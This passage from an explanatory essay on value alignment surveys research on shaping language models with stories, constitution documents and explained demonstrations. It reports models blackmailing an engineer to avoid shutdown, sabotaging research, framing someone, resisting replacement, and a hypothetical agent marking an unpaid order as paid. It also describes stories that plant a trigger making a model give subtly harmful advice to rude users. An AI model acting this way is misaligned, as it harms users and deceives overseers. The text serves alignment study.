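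The labels also don't show how bad an action is. A 5% chance of being acceptable reflects the classifier's confidence, and theft and queue-jumping could both get that figure. Policy shaping would then discourage both equally, and the agent would still prefer theft because it is quicker. Slides from the University of Kentucky's *Practical Value Alignment Using GPT-4o (and T5)* list "black and white morality" as a problem with the comic. The 2025 version of the data therefore adds the principle that each action follows or breaks, chosen from a list of 27. A classifier identified the most fitting principle 53% of the time, and one of the two most fitting 75% of the time. A principle such as "be responsible" gives a reason for the judgement but doesn't show how serious the offence is.

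Missing context causes more basic errors. Hendrycks and colleagues' classifier receives only a short sentence such as "I take the medicine", which is the same for a buyer and a thief, so it has to flag both or neither. GALAD's model also receives the last two descriptions of the scene, which helps if the payment was recent. Even a complete sentence can be hard to label. Al Nahian and colleagues give the example of a boy who apologises to his father and says he thinks he broke his camera. Breaking it was bad and owning up was good, but the comic allows only one label.

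People also disagree about what is acceptable. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed workers 210 scenes that Hendrycks and colleagues' annotators had labelled. The workers agreed with the original label of good or bad 67% of the time, and with the full label, including who was affected and how seriously, 24% of the time. The original annotators had judged actions in isolation, so breaking into a house always counted as bad, while the workers saw the preceding 15 turns. Norms also differ between cultures. The comic teaches American manners, and the researchers who used it propose retraining on other cultures' stories where suitable ones exist. Retraining would require finding stories with equally clear labels and deciding whose norms apply when an agent serves people from several cultures.

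Finally, an agent may find actions that no story describes. Suppose the pharmacy's self-service counter has a menu that lets the agent mark an order as paid, and the game describes this action as "update the order". Nothing in a children's comic resembles it, and the description sounds harmless, so the classifier could well approve it. The agent would then take the medicine without paying, and the record would show a normal purchase.

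## Training language models on stories and on demonstrations

A normative prior evaluates actions that a separate agent proposes. When the agent is a language model, a designer can also train it on stories directly. The designer doesn't have to extract a reward, match events to actions or label the characters as good or bad. Learning to predict the words of the stories can change how the model later behaves as an assistant.

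Developers train AI assistants in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Some developers add midtraining, a shorter stage in which the model does the same with selected documents. These stages produce a base model, which continues any text it receives. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which uses example conversations and reinforcement learning.

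### How a story affects an assistant

Training a model on example conversations is behaviour cloning, and the model usually learns to predict only the replies to the user's messages. When trained on a story, the model learns to predict the whole text, including what the characters do and why. A story about a woman who buys medicine contains no instructions for an assistant, so it affects the assistant only if the model generalises from her behaviour.

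One account of this generalisation is the persona selection model, which Sam Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. A simplified version is

P(action | situation) = Σ P(character | situation) × P(action | character, situation)

where the sum runs over the characters that the model can imitate.

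Suppose a language model runs the errand and can imitate two characters, a considerate assistant who pays 98% of the time and a scheming one who pays 10% of the time. If the considerate character has a weight of 70%, the model pays 72% of the time. Training on stories about considerate assistants might raise that weight to 95%, and the model would then pay 94% of the time. Stories can also change what a character does, again without anyone putting a number on how bad theft is. If considerate people in the stories steal whenever a pharmacist is rude to them, the model may learn to do that too.

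### Blackmail as a test

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its training in response. The researchers measured misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend, in three staged scenarios called honeypots, where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

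Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the honeypots the model acts on its own through tools such as email. They then tried several kinds of training data. Some consisted of example conversations, which they added to Claude Sonnet 4:

| Added conversations | Size | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
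| Assistant declines similar honeypots | About 10,000 transcripts, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Assistant declines similar honeypots and reasons about its values | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on honeypot transcripts in which the assistant always behaved well reduced misalignment by only 7 percentage points. To get better explanations, the researchers had the model write its replies under additional instructions, such as to be transparent and to take ethical uncertainty seriously, and removed these instructions before training. The model still acted acceptably, but now it also discussed in its replies why the alternative was wrong.

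In the errand, a plain transcript would show the agent walking past an open shelf and paying. This behaviour fits both an agent that respects property and one that never noticed the shelf. A transcript with reasons would add that the medicine belongs to the pharmacy until someone pays for it.

In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant takes no action. One user, responsible for the security of a power grid, asks whether to let automated defences act more widely without human approval. The assistant discusses the risks and leaves the decision to the people in charge. Training on these conversations produced the same rate as training on the largest honeypot set, with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. It also produced the best results on an older, broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour.

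The advice format alone explains little of this. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%. The advice data was also closer to the test than its format suggests, because the program that wrote the scenarios started from a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, in which a model takes extreme action to advance its interests.

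The comparison supports training on explained demonstrations, but it doesn't show that any coherent reason would have worked, because the explanations included particular values such as deference to human decisions. "Reasoning" here means the explanation in the reply, since the researchers had switched off the model's separate private reasoning for these data sets.

### Constitution documents and fictional stories

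Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents, then on a generic set of conversations to make them usable as assistants. The comparison model, trained only on the conversations, had a blackmail rate of 65%. These results can't be read as a continuation of the table above, because training there started from a finished assistant and the rates were averaged over three honeypots.

Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive fictional stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The documents imitated ordinary web text such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Kutasov and colleagues also report that training on a varied set of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the rate from over 60% to 25%. The rate kept falling as they increased the amount to 350 million tokens.

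The researchers also tested stories separately. Training on 14 million tokens of fiction about an AI that follows the constitution significantly reduced misalignment on the honeypots, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Another set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, portrayed good mental health, such as a character setting boundaries or handling self-criticism. Adding this set to the other documents reduced misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have the same effect.

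A story can include the character's thoughts, which an ordinary transcript of actions leaves out. The researchers tested whether the document format also mattered by converting sets of constitution documents into question-and-answer conversations with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the conversations. The difference was small on open-ended questions about how to behave.

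Kutasov and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning would erase these effects by further training four versions of a smaller model on tasks that target harmlessness. The versions previously trained on the documents kept their advantage. The test doesn't show what would happen if training rewarded bad behaviour, and they don't claim that their methods would prevent bad behaviour in that case.

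### Learning from human characters

The stories about AI describe characters that obviously resemble the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether stories with only human characters also affect it. The researchers generated short stories of about 500 to 1,000 words in which one person helps another. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and Kimi-K2.6, an open model, to produce these stories when a user asked for one. The training data were therefore conversations, but the assistant in them only told a story. The tests were ordinary conversations on other subjects.

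In the first experiment, some helpers in the stories gave good advice until the other person insulted them, then switched to subtly harmful advice while staying friendly. GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories, of which 100 showed this sabotage. Afterwards, it gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. When all 6,000 stories were harmless, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. In one test, the model gave safe advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then suggested bypassing it after the user was rude.

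The second experiment used a trait that the characters never put into words. They gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration suggested how they felt about the work. One helper's fingers paused over the keyboard at the mention of a spreadsheet function. Kimi-K2.6 then had to choose between spreadsheet tasks and comforting someone:

| Stories used for training | Chose spreadsheets | Chose logic puzzles over comforting films or books |
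|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| No attitude suggested | 43% | 36% |
| Helpers seem to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helpers seem to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The stories contained no logic puzzles, so the model had learned more than an association with the word "spreadsheet". Because the three sets were the same size, the amount of training can't explain their opposite effects.

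The researchers then tested which of two types of characters the assistant would copy. When told not to do something, polite and helpful characters started talking about bees, and dismissive ones about crows. Each type appeared in 4,000 stories. After training, the assistant copied the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. The researchers swapped bees and crows and averaged the results, in case one habit was easier to learn. The difference was smaller when polite people asking for help replaced the dismissive characters. The assistant then copied the helpful characters' habit about 30% of the time and the other habit about 20%.

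*Story Imprinting* calls this the affinity effect: the assistant takes on more from characters who resemble it. Further tests and ablations, in which the researchers changed one part of the setup at a time, give a more detailed picture:

- An instruction to act dismissively made the model switch to the dismissive characters' habit, so it had learned both. Adding features of a rival character to the instruction one at a time mostly increased the use of that character's habit.
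- The effect largely held in a base model trained on the stories as plain documents, but it was much weaker when the researchers mixed in other text resembling pretraining data.
- The habit appeared even when the user triggered it in the first message, which never happened in the stories.
- In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters had no significantly greater effect than stories about humans.

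These results fit only part of the persona selection model. Third-person stories about humans aren't direct evidence of which character the assistant is, and pretraining probably didn't produce a character who talks about bees when told not to do something. In the simplified formula, the stories seem to have changed what helpful characters do, as well as which character the model imitates.

### Adding texts about AI to pretraining

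Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened at a much earlier stage of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the texts about AI. For two of the models, they added about 5.5 billion tokens (roughly 1% of the total) of synthetic news articles, research papers, science-fiction passages and other documents. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving badly.

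The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad action to choose from. The researchers had written thousands of documents about each scenario in the first group of questions and none about those in the second. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action:

| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
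| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |

After post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time and the model trained on the positive documents 9% of the time. Positive documents also helped when the researchers added them only near the end of base-model training. Adding the documents lowered scores on general capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points on average.

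Fiction alone worked much less well. Tice and colleagues tried two sets of stories. For one, they added a cheerful, loyal AI companion to public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*. The other was 28,872 new stories about a virtuous character with a special name. Neither set had much of the effect that the targeted documents had, although the rewritten novels came to 881 million tokens. Tice and colleagues suggest that long stories spend many words on scenery and plot, and that a small model may be unable to generalize from a loyal companion on a raft to a decision about its own shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues' much smaller set of 14 million tokens did help, but they used more capable models and stories written around the constitution.

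The positive result also weakened in a larger trial. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, on Tice and colleagues' documents. One version learned from 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another from 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and a third from neither. All three then received the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training.

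On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. In most chat tests, however, the two versions trained with extra documents behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the one without them. The version trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples on a test of concern for human well-being, but worse in a blackmail scenario. In tests where the models acted with tools, the average scores didn't differ significantly.

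Kutasov and colleagues' experiments differed from OpenAI's in the kind of reinforcement learning, which targeted harmlessness, and in the kind of document. Stories about particular choices may teach a model less than a detailed description of a character and its values. The amount of text is less likely to explain the difference in results, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and Kutasov and colleagues used a similar amount for one of their larger sets.

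### Whether to start early

OpenAI added its documents after pretraining, but the effects might have lasted better if the training had come earlier. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of up to 3 billion parameters. Another language model wrote first-person comments, based on a constitution, on about 10% of the pretraining documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens and followed the same marker that later introduced the assistant's replies. So while the model learned from a web page, it also learned how the intended assistant would react to that page.

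One version saw the comments throughout pretraining and another only at the end. Both learned to predict exactly the same tokens and then had the same post-training. On moral dilemmas about AI that the training hadn't targeted, the early version chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often. The late version did no better than a model trained without the comments. On the harder questions about the constitution, the early version scored 14 points higher. The late version was at least as good at resisting users who tried to trick it into harmful answers.

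This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding that training on the documents late is enough. But their test questions were similar to the documents, whereas Minder and colleagues found that early training helped most on tests less similar to the training data. The advantage on the dilemmas was also only about 4 points for a smaller model with less pretraining. All of these models are far smaller than current commercial ones, and the researchers measured which option a model assigned a higher probability, not what it did in a realistic situation.

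Third-person comments and plain summaries of the documents had almost no effect on how well the smaller models followed the constitution. This suggests that the model has to learn the values as belonging to a speaker it will later become. But the stories in *Story Imprinting* were in the third person and still changed the assistant, perhaps because they showed characters acting in conversations much like the assistant's own.

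Minder and colleagues also rewrote the example replies used in post-training to match the style of the comments. Without this rewriting, most of the benefit on the dilemmas disappeared. When they removed every example that cited a particular article of the constitution from post-training, the early version still cited that article 21% as often as usual, while the model without comments never cited it.

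### Documents that explain ambiguous demonstrations

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used documents to control which values a model learned from demonstrations. The demonstrations were conversations in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could be explained by valuing affordable things or by favouring American ones. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents that gave the first explanation and another copy on documents that gave the second, then trained both on the same conversations. The first copy preferred affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

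The recorded purchase is ambiguous in the same way, since it fits both respect for property and fear of the security camera. A document that explains why shoppers pay could lead a language model to either reading, and the model's behaviour in a shop without a camera would depend on which one it learned. The document acts somewhat like the prior in Bayesian IRL, although nobody writes down a probability for each goal.

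Li and colleagues then wrote guidance on self-preservation and the protection of goals, and tested models in scenarios where an AI email agent learns of its replacement:

| Model | Before | Demonstrations with written reasoning | Documents, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The figures are misalignment rates. Neither the documents alone nor the demonstrations alone came close to the combined result. But with enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them, and its misalignment rate was near zero in both cases.

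### Principles, character or more data

Each of these methods adds data, so some of the improvement could come from additional training and not from the content. The comparisons differ in how well they exclude this:

| Comparison | Was the amount of data equal? |
|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues: honeypots with and without reasons | Roughly; some tests repeated with exactly 8,000 transcripts per set gave similar results |
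| Kutasov and colleagues: documents and stories against none | No |
| *Story Imprinting*: opposite attitudes, or rival characters | Yes |
| Tice and colleagues: good against bad AI | Approximately |
| OpenAI: good against bad AI | Approximately |
| OpenAI: either set against none | No |
| Minder and colleagues: early against late comments | Yes, for the tokens the model learned to predict |
| Li and colleagues: documents plus demonstrations against demonstrations alone | No, though 40 to 60 times as many demonstrations without written reasoning were needed to match the result |
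| Li and colleagues: explained rules against more detailed rules | Yes |

The evidence for principles comes mainly from the honeypots, where the same acceptable actions worked much better with reasons. Li and colleagues ran a stricter test, adding either explanations or more detailed sub-rules of the same total length to five rules. Both improved behaviour, but explanations were better at stopping models from twisting a rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with sub-rules. Reasons therefore help, but partly by giving more detail about what to do.

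A principle such as "pay for what you take" should apply regardless of who the agent thinks it is, unlike "Anna pays", which covers only Anna. Several findings, including the affinity effect and the failure of third-person comments, suggest that models learn partly about a character. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in one honeypot when the AI had a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the new methods, answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

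The variety of the training data and the attention it draws to an issue also matter. OpenAI's good and bad examples often had the same effect, which fits its suggestion that both made the issue more prominent to the model. Kutasov and colleagues got a small improvement by adding tool descriptions to chat exercises in which the tools were useless. Training without stories can also generalise. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behaviour beyond the training domains.

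The three explanations are compatible, but none accounts for all the results. More data can't explain why equal sets of stories moved preferences in opposite directions, and character can't easily explain why documents about badly behaved AI did no harm in OpenAI's chat tests. The evidence for the explanation based on reasons is encouraging, but much of it comes from Anthropic's own models and from variations on one kind of test.

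### Did stories about hostile AI cause the blackmail?

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in such stories usually do. Changing Claude's name affected its behaviour, which supports this explanation, since a different name makes the safety-trained character less relevant. Training on positive stories also helped, which fits the explanation but doesn't show that science fiction caused the blackmail. Nobody removed science fiction from Claude's pretraining to see whether the blackmail stopped.

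Tice and colleagues came closer. Removing most text about AI from pretraining reduced bad choices from 45% to 31%, so that text had an influence, though bad choices remained common without it. However, their filter removed news and research as well as fiction, and favourable accounts as well as hostile ones. Adding documents about badly behaved AI throughout training raised the rate by only 6 points, and after post-training that model made bad choices 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. When the documents were added only at the end, the rate was still 43% after post-training.

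Human stories may also contribute. *Story Imprinting* cites work by Roger Grosse and colleagues, who estimated which training documents had most influenced a model's statement that it didn't want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

Stories about hostile AI therefore probably made bad behaviour somewhat more likely, but the evidence doesn't show that they caused the blackmail. There is better evidence that a lack of safety training for agents with tools was the cause, because changes to that training reduced the misbehaviour while the pretraining stayed the same.

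### What else a story can teach

Stories may also teach a model lessons that their writer did not intend. In another *Story Imprinting* experiment, the stories mentioned objects such as a sweatshirt or a cup with a university's name on it. The researchers inserted the names last, so characters from elite and other universities were otherwise the same. GPT-4.1 copied the habits of the elite characters in 49.6% of cases and those of the others in 21.7%. It also moved towards the elite characters' moral views. When they argued for putting future generations first, 54.8% of its free-form answers argued for this too, compared with 21.1% when they argued for people alive today.

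Sometimes the subject of the stories matters more than who defends which view. GPT-4.1 originally chose a charity for future generations over another charity 16.3% of the time. After training on stories that assigned the two views to universities at random, it chose that charity 69.2% of the time, even though both views had advocates. A designer who compared only the two versions in which elite universities defended one view or the other would have missed most of this change.

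A story about the pharmacy can have the same problem. Suppose the shopper waits her turn, pays and takes the medicine home, but to make the scene livelier, the writer has her sigh at the line and glance at the open shelf. A reward built from the story's events would ignore the sigh. A language model might learn that considerate people pay but hate waiting, and choose other errands when it can. If a charming shopper cheats a rude pharmacist in one story out of sixty, the model may also learn to cheat rude people, and a test with polite pharmacists wouldn't reveal it.
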